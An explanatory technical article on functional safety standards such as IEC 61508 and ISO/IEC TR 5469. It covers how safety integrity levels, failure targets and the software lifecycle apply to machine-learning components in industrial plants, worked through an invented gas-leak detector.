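# Functional safety and cybersecurity standards for machine learning in industrial automation

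## How industrial safety and security standards work

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical technology, illustrates this with an electric motor in its introductory guide, IEC (2004). A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is an example of functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat guards against the same hazard, but it doesn't count as functional safety because it protects the motor without sensing or responding to anything.

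Two families of standards cover safety and cybersecurity in factories and process plants. IEC 61508 and the sector standards that build on it set out how engineers design and approve protective systems. ISA/IEC 62443 covers the cybersecurity of the control equipment around them. Committees wrote both families for software whose behaviour engineers specify in advance and change only through a controlled procedure. A machine learning component takes its behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, describes such technology as starting to reach applications that affect safety. It adds that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some expressly forbid it.

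### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

A safety function is an action, such as closing a valve, that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there to protect against a specific hazard. Engineers use a hazard analysis to determine what the function must do, then a risk assessment to determine how certain it must be that the function will work. In an example from IEC, operators lift a hinged cover to clean a machine's rotating blade. The hazard analysis might show that a brake must come on before the cover rises more than 5 mm, and that the blade must then stop within one second. The risk assessment considers how severe the injury could be (a bruise or an amputated hand) and how often somebody lifts the cover. Here, the required safety integrity level is SIL 2.

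A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades of required risk reduction, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest). It applies to a function, not a device. In a process-plant example from IEC (2022), a set of slides on the standard, valve Y must open within two seconds when the pressure in vessel X reaches 2.6 bar, at SIL 2. The SIL covers the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic solver (the controller that makes the decision) to the final element (the valve). A transmitter advertised as "SIL 2" is therefore at most suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, and the rest of the chain must also qualify. The process industry calls the equipment that carries out such functions a safety instrumented system (SIS).

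IEC 61508 gives examples of methods for determining a SIL, but it does not prescribe a method or set the SIL for any application. Part 5 of the standard includes a severity matrix, and IEC (2016) describes risk graphs for process plants, in which a team assesses the consequences, the exposure of people and the likelihood of the event, then reads off a level. The team has to calibrate the graph first, so a SIL always depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

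Each SIL has a numerical target, expressed as either PFD or PFH. PFD is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, and is used for functions that sit idle until something goes wrong. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor maker, puts the limit for this low-demand mode at one demand a year. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, and is used for functions that act more often or continuously. The bands below come from PR electronics, another instrument maker, and the matching risk reduction values come from the IEC slides.

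| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

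In low-demand operation the risk reduction factor is simply 1/PFD, and the frequency of the accident after protection is the frequency before it multiplied by the PFD. Suppose that an unprotected process would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 stretches that to about 800 years. Its PFD is 1/80, or 0.0125, which is SIL 1. (The slide by IEC from which this case comes also assigns the factor of 80 to the SIL 2 band. That is a slip, since SIL 2 starts above 100.)

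In the simplest PFD calculation, a single device develops hidden dangerous faults at a constant rate λ, and technicians find them only in a proof test every T hours. A fault stays hidden for half that interval on average, so the PFD is roughly λT/2. With one dangerous fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.0044, well within the SIL 2 range. If the plant tests every three years instead, the PFD rises to 0.013 and the same hardware supports only SIL 1. Real calculations also account for redundancy, imperfect tests and faults that hit several channels at once, but the PFD always depends on maintenance.

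The current edition of the basic standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), also allows no failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, because IEC considers these the best that relatively complex electronics can currently achieve. Where one system carries out several safety functions without enough independence between them, IEC applies the requirements of the highest SIL to the entire system. This rule would readily apply to a learned component that shares a computer with other safety functions.

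### Random and systematic failures

The λ in that calculation covers only random hardware failures, which come from physical degradation, such as a contact welding shut or a seal hardening. Nobody can tell when a particular part will fail, but large numbers of similar parts fail at fairly steady rates, which engineers can turn into probabilities.

A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design error, that only a change to the design or process can remove. Software does not wear out, so all its own failures are systematic. If a programmer typed the wrong pressure limit, the function will fail every time the pressure falls between the wrong limit and the right one, and replacing the computer will not fix it. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and the growing importance of systematic failures in complex systems drove the invention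 of the SIL.

The best-known evidence for that shift comes from a small study by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The HSE examined 34 incidents involving control systems at chemical and petroleum plants and on machinery, and sorted them by the stage at which the primary cause arose. IEC reproduces the results: 44% in the specification, 15% in design and implementation, 6% in installation and commissioning, 15% in operation and maintenance, and 20% in changes after commissioning. With only 34 cases, the 44% is about 15 incidents, so the exact shares deserve little weight. It is harder to dismiss the broad pattern that nearly two thirds of the causes were in place before the equipment entered service, with specification errors the largest group. Omron's *Is IEC 61508 Only Concerned About Ensuring Safety By Improving Reliability?*, which reproduces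 an answer from IEC's website, explains that under the standard the correct specification of a function matters as well as its reliability.

IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures through prescribed methods. It lists techniques for specification, design, coding and testing, and requires more rigour as the required safety integrity level rises. Following these methods gives an element a systematic capability, which is a graded measure of confidence that its development has avoided and controlled systematic faults. IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but a developer who has met all the requirements may consider the numerical target achieved.

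When a company states that a computer-based function has a PFD below 0.01, a calculation supports the claim for the hardware. For the software, the claim relies on the assumption that people who followed the prescribed methods left too few mistakes to affect the number. Decades of engineering practice support this assumption, but that practice concerned written programs. ISO/IEC notes that the development of learned functions is driven more by data than by a specification, and concludes that the catalogue of measures against systematic failure needs to be extended for them.

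### The safety lifecycle

The standard organizes the prescribed methods into a sequence of work called the overall safety lifecycle, which has 16 phases in the 2010 edition. The first five cover the concept, the scope, the hazard and risk analysis, the overall safety requirements, and the allocation of those requirements to particular systems. Three planning phases follow, for operation and maintenance, for validation, and for installation. Engineers then write the detailed requirements for the electronic safety system, build it, and build any other protection the analysis showed to be necessary, such as a relief valve or a blast wall. Installation and validation come next, followed by operation and maintenance, modification, and decommissioning. The phase for building the electronic system contains two smaller lifecycles, one for the system and one for its software.

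Each phase produces documents that the next one relies on. Verification checks that a phase has met its objectives, and validation checks that the finished system meets the safety requirements. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor then judges whether the project has achieved functional safety. IEC sets minimum levels of independence for assessors. Depending on the case, the assessor may be another person, department or organisation.

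Modification warrants its own phase because 20% of the incidents HSE studied began with changes after commissioning. Before altering a safety function, a team works out what the change would affect and returns to the earliest lifecycle phase affected. A conventional shutdown system might go through this process every few years, whereas a company that wanted to retrain a model monthly would have to repeat it each time.

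### Who writes the documents and who certifies

IEC 61508 comes from subcommittee 65A (SC 65A) of IEC's technical committee 65. Of its seven parts, Part 1 holds the general requirements, Part 2 covers hardware and systems, Part 3 covers software and Part 4 defines terms. Those four are basic safety publications, which other IEC committees should use when they write standards for their own sectors.

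A third edition of IEC 61508 is close. Voting on Parts 1 and 2 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entries *IEC 61508-1 ED3* and *IEC 61508-2 ED3* in Genorma's standards catalogue. Part 3, which covers software, reached the final-draft stage in June, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3* from DPS, Albania's standards directorate. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, says in *Standards Development* that it expects the new edition in early 2027, so the 2010 edition still applies in December 2026.

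| Document | Field | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in any sector | IEC SC 65A |
| IEC 61511 | Safety instrumented systems in process plants | IEC SC 65A; ISA84 in the US |
| IEC 62061 | Safety-related control systems on machinery | IEC TC 44 |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of machine controls | ISO/TC 199 |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Cybersecurity of industrial automation | ISA99 with IEC |
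| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |

IEC 61511 is the sector standard for process plants. iTeh Standards' *Functional safety* (2017) describes its first part as an implementation of IEC 61508 for the process sector. Plant designers and operators generally follow IEC 61511, while manufacturers of new safety devices follow IEC 61508. A company that develops a novel machine learning detector must therefore meet the stricter software rules of IEC 61508, even if the detector is meant for a process plant.

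In the United States, the ISA84 committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA) wrote the standard on which the first edition of IEC 61511 drew, and later adopted the second edition without modification as ANSI/ISA-61511. According to ISA, several members had concerns about the guidance in Part 2, so the committee added a foreword that refers readers to its own technical reports, such as ISA-TR84.00.07 on the effectiveness of fire and gas detection.

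Machinery has two overlapping safety standards. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), and its latest consolidated edition is 2.2, dated March 2026 (IEC, 2026). ISO 13849 uses a separate scale of performance levels, from a to e. For security, the ISA99 committee and IEC jointly develop ISA/IEC 62443. IEC requires the safety hazard analysis to consider malicious and unauthorised actions, but leaves the countermeasures to the security standards.

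The letters before a document's number show its type, which determines whether it can contain requirements. An international standard can contain requirements, marked by the word "shall", against which a company can claim conformity. A technical specification (TS) can also contain requirements, but its subject is still developing or lacks the agreement needed for a full standard. A technical report (TR) contains only information, so a company cannot conform to it. One series can include all three types. In the security series, IEC lists Part 1-1 as a specification, Part 3-1 as a report and most of the others as standards. The IEC 61511 pack, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), combines three standards with two technical reports.

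Requirements in a technical specification can later become part of a standard. IEC published IEC TS 61508-3-1, a technical specification on reusing existing software, in 2016. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new Part 3, moves the specification's requirements into the main text. The draft's status matters because, according to its cover, the text may change and should not be used for reference. It was a committee draft for vote, a stage followed by a final draft and then publication.

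A published standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or a regulator gives it force. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not by itself create a presumption of legal compliance in the EU. English law, though, requires companies to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, and Ladkin (2008) reports that the regulator, HSE, uses IEC 61508 to assess whether a safety-critical system meets that requirement.

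Independent bodies such as the German TÜV organisations, rather than IEC itself, certify against IEC 61508. Gofore notes that "safety certification" in the industry often means such a third-party assessment of a component. The builder of a complete safety system can reuse the component within the limits stated in its documents, but must still show that the whole system meets its SIL. For security, IEC describes certificates for several parts of the 62443 series under the IECEE, a conformity-assessment scheme. ISASecure, a rival scheme, also certifies industrial components, and Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (2026) covers its newest programme.

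### Learned components and their three uses

Developers create a learned component by training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters, sometimes millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Using the trained model on new inputs is called inference. A frozen model's parameters do not change in operation, so engineers can test the same model that will run in the plant. Online learning updates the parameters while the model is in service. ISO/IEC warns that this undermines verification and validation because the model's behaviour moves step by step away from what the engineers tested. The report adds that a model that keeps learning from what it sees most often can gradually lose its fit to rare conditions, which are the reason a low-demand safety function exists. Freezing the model removes that problem, though the plant around it can still change.

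How much these standards matter for a model depends on its role in the system. ISO/IEC distinguishes three uses. In one, the model works inside the safety function. On a gas compressor, for example, it might decide whether gas is escaping and the compressor must stop. If the model misses a leak, the compressor does not shut down, so the full burden of proof applies to the model.

Alternatively, a model may control the equipment while a conventional safety function protects it. A learned controller could adjust the compressor's speed to save energy, with a separate hard-wired trip on high pressure. The safety case then rests mainly on the trip, which engineers can build and certify by established methods. However, the controller still affects the analysis. If it pushes the machine towards its limits so often that the trip acts several times a year, the trip is no longer in low-demand mode,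 and the agreed PFD target is the wrong measure.

The remaining use is in development, where an engineer might have an AI system draft the shutdown logic or generate test cases. No learned model runs in the plant, but an error in the tool's output can become a systematic fault in the safety function, so someone has to catch it first.

### A learned gas-leak detector

The first use is the hardest. In an invented example, a gas plant has a compressor in a closed hall, where a leak could build up an explosive cloud. The operator wants a detector that combines readings from fixed gas sensors with images from infrared cameras. If a trained, frozen model detects a leak from these inputs, the logic solver stops the compressor and closes the valves that feed it. IEC lists fire and gas systems among the typical applications of IEC 61508, so the model is the only new part of this setup.

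The risk assessment assigned this function SIL 2 in low-demand operation, which means a PFD below 0.01. If the hall has a dangerous leak once every five years, the function may miss no more than about one every 500 years. A false alarm does not count towards the PFD because a needless shutdown leaves the compressor in a safe state, but it interrupts production and makes operators more likely to switch the detector off.

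The limit of 0.01 covers the entire chain. Suppose the sensors, cameras, computer and valves together contribute 0.006 through random hardware failures. IEC 61508 does not allocate the remaining 0.004 to the model's errors, so a model does not qualify simply by missing fewer than one leak in 250. If the model overlooks a certain kind of leak because steam hides the plume or the training images contained nothing like it, it will overlook the same scene again, however new the hardware is. Under the standard's definition, this is a systematic failure, and the developer has to address it with evidence about how the model was developed.

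## What IEC 61508 asks of software, and why machine learning does not fit

Part 3 of IEC 61508 sets the rules for safety software, including the evidence that the developer of the gas-leak detector would need to produce. In the 2010 edition, these rules apply to any software that forms part of a safety system or that engineers use to develop one, so they cover both the code that runs the finished model and the program that trained it.

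Developers usually follow the V-model. Down the left side of the V, they write the safety requirements, the architecture, the design of each module and finally the code. Up the right side, they test single modules, then groups of modules, then the software on its hardware, and finally validate the result against the safety requirements. Each test checks the software against a description written on the left side. IEC 61508 allows any other lifecycle that meets the same objectives, so a team could train a model in repeated cycles, but the team would still need a description to test it against.

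### How the tables grade techniques

Ten tables in Annex A of Part 3 list techniques for the stages of this work, and nine in Annex B break down some of the entries. For each SIL, the tables grade a technique as HR (highly recommended), R (recommended), NR (positively not recommended) or a dash (no recommendation either way). A developer who leaves out an HR technique or uses an NR one has to justify the choice and agree it with the assessor.

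| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests enter every module | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests run every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome | R | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

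IEC warns that selecting recommended techniques does not by itself guarantee the required integrity, which also depends on whether the methods, languages and tools complement one another throughout development.

### From the requirement to the validated program

If the gas plant used a conventional trip instead of a learned detector, the software requirement might be to stop the compressor when at least two of three sensors read above 20% of the lower explosive limit (the lowest concentration of gas in air that will burn) for two seconds. This requirement covers every combination of readings, and a programmer can turn it directly into code.

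The learned detector can have an equally clear top-level requirement, such as detecting any leak above 0.1 kg per second within ten seconds. However, the requirement describes leaks, while the model receives pixels and sensor readings. Nobody has specified which pixel patterns indicate a leak at night, in steam or behind pipework, and a plant that had such a specification would have little need for machine learning. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian on a road, whose developers would have to anticipate cases such as a person in a wheelchair. In machine learning, the specification is replaced by the choice of training data and the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training.

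Parts of a learned function can still have a precise specification. ISO/IEC points to existing standards for sensors that detect people, which break detection into measurable parts. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces it. This approach works well for measuring distance, but it is harder to see how it would work for telling gas from steam.

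When designing the architecture, developers divide the software into modules and trace each requirement to the module that fulfils it. The conventional trip might have one module for voting, one for timing and one for the output. In a neural network, no layer is responsible for detecting leaks in steam or leaks at night. If the developer adds training images of leaks in steam, the model's response to leaks at night may also change. ISO/IEC contrasts this with conventional design, where measures against different hazards usually do not interfere with each other and engineers can check each one separately.

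Many other architectural techniques also apply to learned components. ISO/IEC reviews the tables row by row and accepts error-detecting codes, fixed memory allocation and guaranteed response times, among others. It intends this review only for the parts of an AI system that can comply with existing standards, so a row marked "applicable" does not mean that a whole network is acceptable. At least one rating also looks too strict, because ISO/IEC considers stateless design, in which the software keeps nothing from one calculation to the next, inappropriate for AI, yet a frozen network that processes each image separately is stateless.

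For module design and coding, the tables include limits on module size, complexity and risky programming constructs such as recursion. These limits make sense for the libraries that run a model. For the model itself, ISO/IEC suggests limiting the number of nodes, layers or connections instead of lines of code. This is a weak substitute because programmers keep modules short so that a reviewer can understand them, and a reviewer cannot understand even a small network of 10,000 parameters by reading it.

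The mismatch is clearest in testing. The conventional trip code contains a decision to trip if at least two sensors are high. Two tests, one with a single high sensor and one with two, cover both branches, and each branch corresponds to part of the requirement. A neural network typically has no such branches. Its code multiplies and adds in the same way for every image, so a single photograph of an empty hall can run every statement, and the developer could report 100% statement coverage without testing the model on an image of a leak.

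The inputs to a machine learning model vary too much for testers to try them all. For example, the number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 740,000 digits. According to ISO/IEC, testing conventional software is efficient because the structure of the program corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem. Most models learned from data lack this correspondence, so some established test methods become inefficient or don't work at all.

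Validation is easier to adapt. The team can release gas in the hall, or simulate a release, and see whether the compressor stops. ISO/IEC also accepts this kind of black-box testing, which ignores the inside of the software, for AI. In a conventional project, validation confirms what the team already has reason to believe from the earlier stages. With a learned model, the team has to rely mostly on validation, and each test is informative only about similar leaks.

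### Code that can comply and parameters that cannot

Most of these difficulties come from only one part of a learned component. A simple neural network computes

F(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the list of input values, φ is a fixed function, and training sets the numbers vᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ. The inference code is the program that carries out this calculation. Its specification can be complete: for any inputs and any parameters, it must return the value of the formula, within a stated rounding error and a stated time. Developers can trace that requirement to modules, test them separately and follow coding rules. They can also choose suitable tools. ISO/IEC notes that TensorFlow, a common framework for training, is off-the-shelf software, while TensorRT, which converts a trained model into a program for inference, has certification.

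None of this work checks whether the parameters are right. If poor training images produced parameters that make the network mistake gas for steam, correct code will repeat that mistake every time. ISO/IEC compares the model without its parameters to a software library or a compiler, which must work correctly but contains little knowledge about the application. The application's safety depends on both the model and the parameters.

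ISO/IEC accepts that existing standards can cover learned parameters if engineers have analysed and verified them. Suppose an algorithm learned that the alarm should sound when 0.7 times one sensor reading plus 0.3 times another exceeds a limit. An engineer could check this rule against the physics of the hall and adopt it like any other. For ISO/IEC, the major challenge is models such as complex neural networks, whose parameters nobody can understand well enough to verify. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, similarly says in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that conventional standards can cover a network's learning algorithm but do not comprehensively address the kinds of error associated with AI components.

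Part 3 also has an annex on "data driven systems", which IEC describes by the programming language they use and how far engineers configure them with data, such as an alarm limit in a controller. This data differs from the weights of a neural network because someone chose the alarm limit and can explain it, while training sets the weights without anyone choosing them individually.

### What the standard says about artificial intelligence

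Row 5 of Table A.2, which covers software architecture, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It is rated NR (not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4, as is dynamic reconfiguration in the row below.

Clause C.3.9 in Part 7 of the standard describes the technique. It says that AI-based systems may efficiently support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision in diverse channels (separate channels that do the same job by different means), because the "rules might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". This reasoning fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s much better than a network trained on images, which has no rules derived from a specification. The clause also says that the approach may avoid certain common specification faults, so it reads more like a recommendation than a warning.

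*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) explains the NR by reading the two rows together. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe for the certifier TÜV Rheinland. They take the table to concern AI that responds to a fault in the control system by correcting or rearranging it, which would make the system unpredictable. A learned component that performs the function itself would be a feature of the system rather than a reaction to its faults. The gas-leak detector would therefore fall outside row 5.

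Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read the row more broadly, citing it for their claim that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They argue that AI can make it harder to achieve several properties that software should have under the standard, including correctness against the specification, predictable behaviour and a testable design. Those are fair concerns about neural networks, but the row covers only one technique. Even for that technique, NR requires a justification but is not a ban, and SIL 1 has no adverse grade.

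The architecture table in *Railway Applications*, a European railway software standard, has a general entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" that does not mention fault correction. The working group plans an amendment to clarify that the table is mainly for the architecture of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

In practice, IEC 61508 comes close to banning AI. According to IET, current practice under the standard does not allow AI components to directly implement safety-related applications. Row 5 is a poor explanation for this. ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that the row was under review for future editions, but deleting it would resolve none of the difficulties with specification and testing.

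### The argument from the missing specification

These difficulties add up to a more serious argument against learned safety functions:

1. A developer may claim a SIL for software because the developer followed the prescribed methods.
2. Those methods presuppose a specification of what the software should do.
3. A learned function has no such specification.
4. Following the methods therefore does not support a SIL claim for a learned function.

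The first premise is accepted in IEC 61508 because of experience with written programs, and that experience cannot be assumed to apply to software developed in another way.

The second premise has exceptions. An error-detecting code can reveal corrupted memory without any description of what a gas leak looks like. But such techniques only show that the computer is running the program as stored. To show that the program does the right thing, an engineer needs a statement of what it should do, and tracing, module testing and validation all rely on one.

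The third premise is too strong. The leak detector has a top-level specification, and conventional specifications also have gaps, as the HSE's incident study showed. IET gives the example of a rule that no vehicle shall pass a red traffic light, which omits the cases where the signal fails or a police officer waves traffic through. According to IET, engineers can trace a conventional system's behaviour back to a stated requirement, even an incomplete one. With a learned function, they may struggle to identify the missing case or explain why the system behaved as it did.

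Training data alone do not determine what a network will do, which counts against treating them as its specification. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, reports in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (2022) that a Cambridge group around Ross Anderson trained networks on the same data in a different order and obtained different behaviour. Two programs that meet the same written specification can also differ, but whoever writes the specification can say which differences matter, and a set of images contains no such statement.

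The argument holds in a narrower form. The prescribed methods can support a claim for the inference code, but they leave the learned parameters largely unsupported. Other evidence might still support them, and IET calls for alternative safety arguments to close the gap. In the mailing-list discussion *AI and safety*, Ladkin (2018) rejected the idea that engineers can learn only by building experience of what goes wrong, and argued that the way to proceed under IEC 61508 is to demonstrate the case for a network in its specific function.

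### Counting the errors of a frozen model

A frozen network is deterministic software, so the same image always produces the same answer. Engineers may be unable to predict which leaks it will miss, but they can test it on a large sample of leaks and count the misses. The measured error rate could perhaps substitute for the missing specification.

Braband and Schäbe develop this idea. They point out that machine learning resembles statistical curve fitting, and conclude that an assessor should require statistically predictable behaviour. Part of the failure budget for the SIL then covers the model's errors. The leak detector's model, for example, could use the 0.004 of that budget that the hardware leaves.

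They work through a deliberately simple case. A classifier sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement, and the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution. Everything up to a threshold z counts as left. If the left group has mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of wrongly sorting a left object to the right is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer does not know m and σ and has to estimate them from a sample. To be cautious, the developer calculates α with unfavourable values from the ends of two confidence ranges. Each range has a probability γ of missing the true value on the unfavourable side, so the classifier needs a budget of α + 2γ. For SIL 1, where the total PFD limit is 0.1, Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the classifier, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. The same split of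 the leak detector's 0.004 would leave 0.002 for α and 0.001 for γ.

The calculation works because Braband and Schäbe assumed they knew the shape of the distributions. They call the example academic for that reason and pose a harder problem, in which a developer must separate two groups of points on a plane without knowing how they were generated. This problem still has only two dimensions, compared with hundreds of thousands for a camera image. Braband and Schäbe ask what assumptions would support a safety argument for the result and could be checked in practice. If no such argument is possible, they write, at least some classes of AI algorithm cannot be used in safety applications.

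The proposal also conflicts with the standard's own categories, because the model's misses are systematic failures, and IEC considers the probability of such failures unquantifiable in general. The conflict disappears only if the randomness comes from the plant, where leaks take unpredictable forms. The error rate then describes how often leaks will take a form that the model misses. It holds only for conditions like those in the sample, and a new steam line in the hall could invalidate it. ISO/IEC calls this use of statistics relatively novel, although the 2010 tables already list probabilistic testing as a technique for software.

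Ladkin (2024) is more doubtful, and argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle black-box software. Statistical evaluation could in theory fill the gap, but it remains controversial for safety-related software. Operating experience is unlikely to fill it, because Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at three million failure-free hours for SIL 1, or about 340 years for a single device, and at 300 million hours for SIL 4.

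In *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, Ladkin (2022) also doubted that many of the people working on ISO/IEC's technical report understood machine learning. The 2024 article makes a more specific criticism. As Ladkin reads the report, an AI system contains a store of knowledge, which Ladkin calls an oracle, and a conventional program that queries it. This does not describe a learned controller such as the one NASA flew in a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s, in which a neural network adjusted the commands so that the pilot could fly normally with damaged control surfaces. Such a network helps steer the aircraft, and any safety function has to sit between it and the actuators.

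Ladkin's quotations differ from the published report, which now separates the model from its parameters, so some of the criticism no longer applies. The point about controllers still applies, though it matters less for a leak detector, which has a single task. For such components, Ladkin proposes a simple test of which queries the system will send to the model and whether one can argue that the model is accurate on them. For the detector, those queries include every scene the cameras might record during a real leak. Since nobody can list all of these scenes, the argument has to rest on the statistical evidence that Ladkin considers controversial.

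Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid an extensive safety assessment of the AI: use it only where its errors have no critical consequences, or have a sufficiently simple conventional system, built to the required SIL, check every dangerous decision and block the harmful ones. In the compressor hall, the old two-out-of-three trip could stay in service and stop the machine regardless of the model's output. The model could then add early warning of leaks that have not yet reached the fixed sensors, but the plant could claim SIL 2 only for leaks that the trip can detect on its own.

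## How IEC and ISO now classify AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), grades AI on two axes. The technology class expresses how far engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to an AI technology. The usage level expresses how directly that technology affects a safety function. For example, a plant that keeps its existing compressor trip and adds a learned model for early warning needs different evidence from a plant that lets the model stop the compressor.

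IEC has adopted the classes in drafts of the third edition of IEC 61508, where it calls them "software technology classes". ISO/IEC TS 22440, which a joint working group is still writing, is to set additional requirements for the middle class.

The ISO/IEC document presents the scheme only as an example. IEC 61508 ranks three ways of reducing risk: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The ISO/IEC document covers only AI in protective systems and in their development, so it offers no method for AI used in inherently safe design, such as a system that redesigns a process to hold a smaller amount of explosive gas.

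### Technology classes I to III

To find the class, developers start with the properties the safety function needs. ISO/IEC expects them to select these case by case, using existing standards such as IEC 61508 and, for machinery, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. They also consider AI-specific factors, including transparency, changes in the environment, resistance to malicious inputs and the maturity of the technology. For the leak detector, the properties might include a low rate of missed leaks, a guaranteed response time and stable behaviour when a camera lens gets dirty.

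Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. The earlier example, a learned rule that weights two sensor readings, could qualify.

In class II, existing standards are not enough, but developers can still identify methods, such as extra verification and validation, that give the technology the required properties.

Class III is for technology that existing standards cannot handle and for which developers cannot identify a sufficient set of other methods either.

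According to the introduction of the ISO/IEC document, a model is easier to accept when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs, because engineers can then obtain a transparent and sufficiently complete model and demonstrate that it meets functional safety requirements. For example, a model that predicts the pressure drop along a pipe has to agree with fluid mechanics, but no comparable theory exists for camera images of gas plumes.

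The class therefore depends on the application as well as the algorithm. The same type of network might be class II when it monitors a closed hall through fixed cameras, and class III on a robot that moves around an outdoor site. Parts of one component can also fall into different classes. The leak detector's inference code could meet the ordinary software rules and count as class I, while its learned parameters could not.

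The boundary between classes II and III is partly circular. To assign class II, a developer must already know methods that will satisfy the properties, which is much of what an assessor wants to find out. Assigning class II in the first project plan is therefore a prediction, which the developer may have to revise when the evidence comes in.

### Usage levels A1 to D

ISO/IEC defines six usage levels. In the table, the examples for A2 (diagnostics), C (a changed demand rate) and D (a sandbox, or isolated software environment) follow ISO/IEC's suggestions. The other three examples are invented.

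| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A model stops the compressor when it detects a leak |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model warns technicians that a shutdown valve is starting to stick |
| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system; the resulting function can decide automatically | A language model writes shutdown logic for the controller |
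| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system; no automated decision is possible | A language model searches a maintenance manual for contradictions |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A learned speed controller changes how often the pressure trip must act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and has no effect on it | A model forecasts energy use inside a sandbox |

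Level A2 covers a wide range of risk. ISO/IEC notes that the evaluation of a diagnostic can change with its role, since one diagnostic may be critical and another a minor contributor among many. In the earlier proof-test example, hardware that supported SIL 2 with yearly tests supported only SIL 1 with a test every three years. If a plant relies on a learned diagnostic to extend a valve's test interval in this way, the SIL 2 claim depends on the model finding most of the faults that arise between tests, even though the model never moves the valve.

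B1 and B2 are harder to distinguish. The ISO/IEC definitions depend on whether the function can make automated decisions, and do not mention how much of it the AI wrote. A tool that suggests a few extra test cases for an automatic trip might therefore count as B1, along with a tool that writes the whole trip. Whether somebody independently checks the output matters more to a safety engineer.

ISO/IEC's Level C includes AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as well as AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. The level can therefore cover both a harmful influence, such as a controller that runs a compressor closer to its limits, and a helpful one, such as a camera that gives operators an early warning.

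### How the class and level combine

The combined table shows what each pairing means for the developer:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing functional safety standards apply | The developer needs an appropriate set of requirements for that level | No known set of methods reduces the risk enough |
| D | No specific safety requirements for the AI | No specific safety requirements for the AI | No specific safety requirements for the AI |

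At level D, engineers have to show by conventional means that the sandbox isolates the model from the safety function, so that the model cannot, for instance, use up the memory or processor time that the function needs. If they succeed, the model's class doesn't matter, and the model could even keep learning in service.

ISO/IEC calls the resulting table a qualitative overview of relative risk. A class II model at level A1 falls in the same cell whether the safety function needs SIL 1 or SIL 3, so a developer can see from the table that additional evidence is necessary but not how much. For that, ISO/IEC offers possible solutions in later clauses on verification and validation, control measures and development processes.

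### Classifying the leak detector

In one design, the model's output goes straight to the logic solver, which stops the compressor and closes the valves. The model works inside the safety system, and no person has to approve the shutdown, so the usage level is A1.

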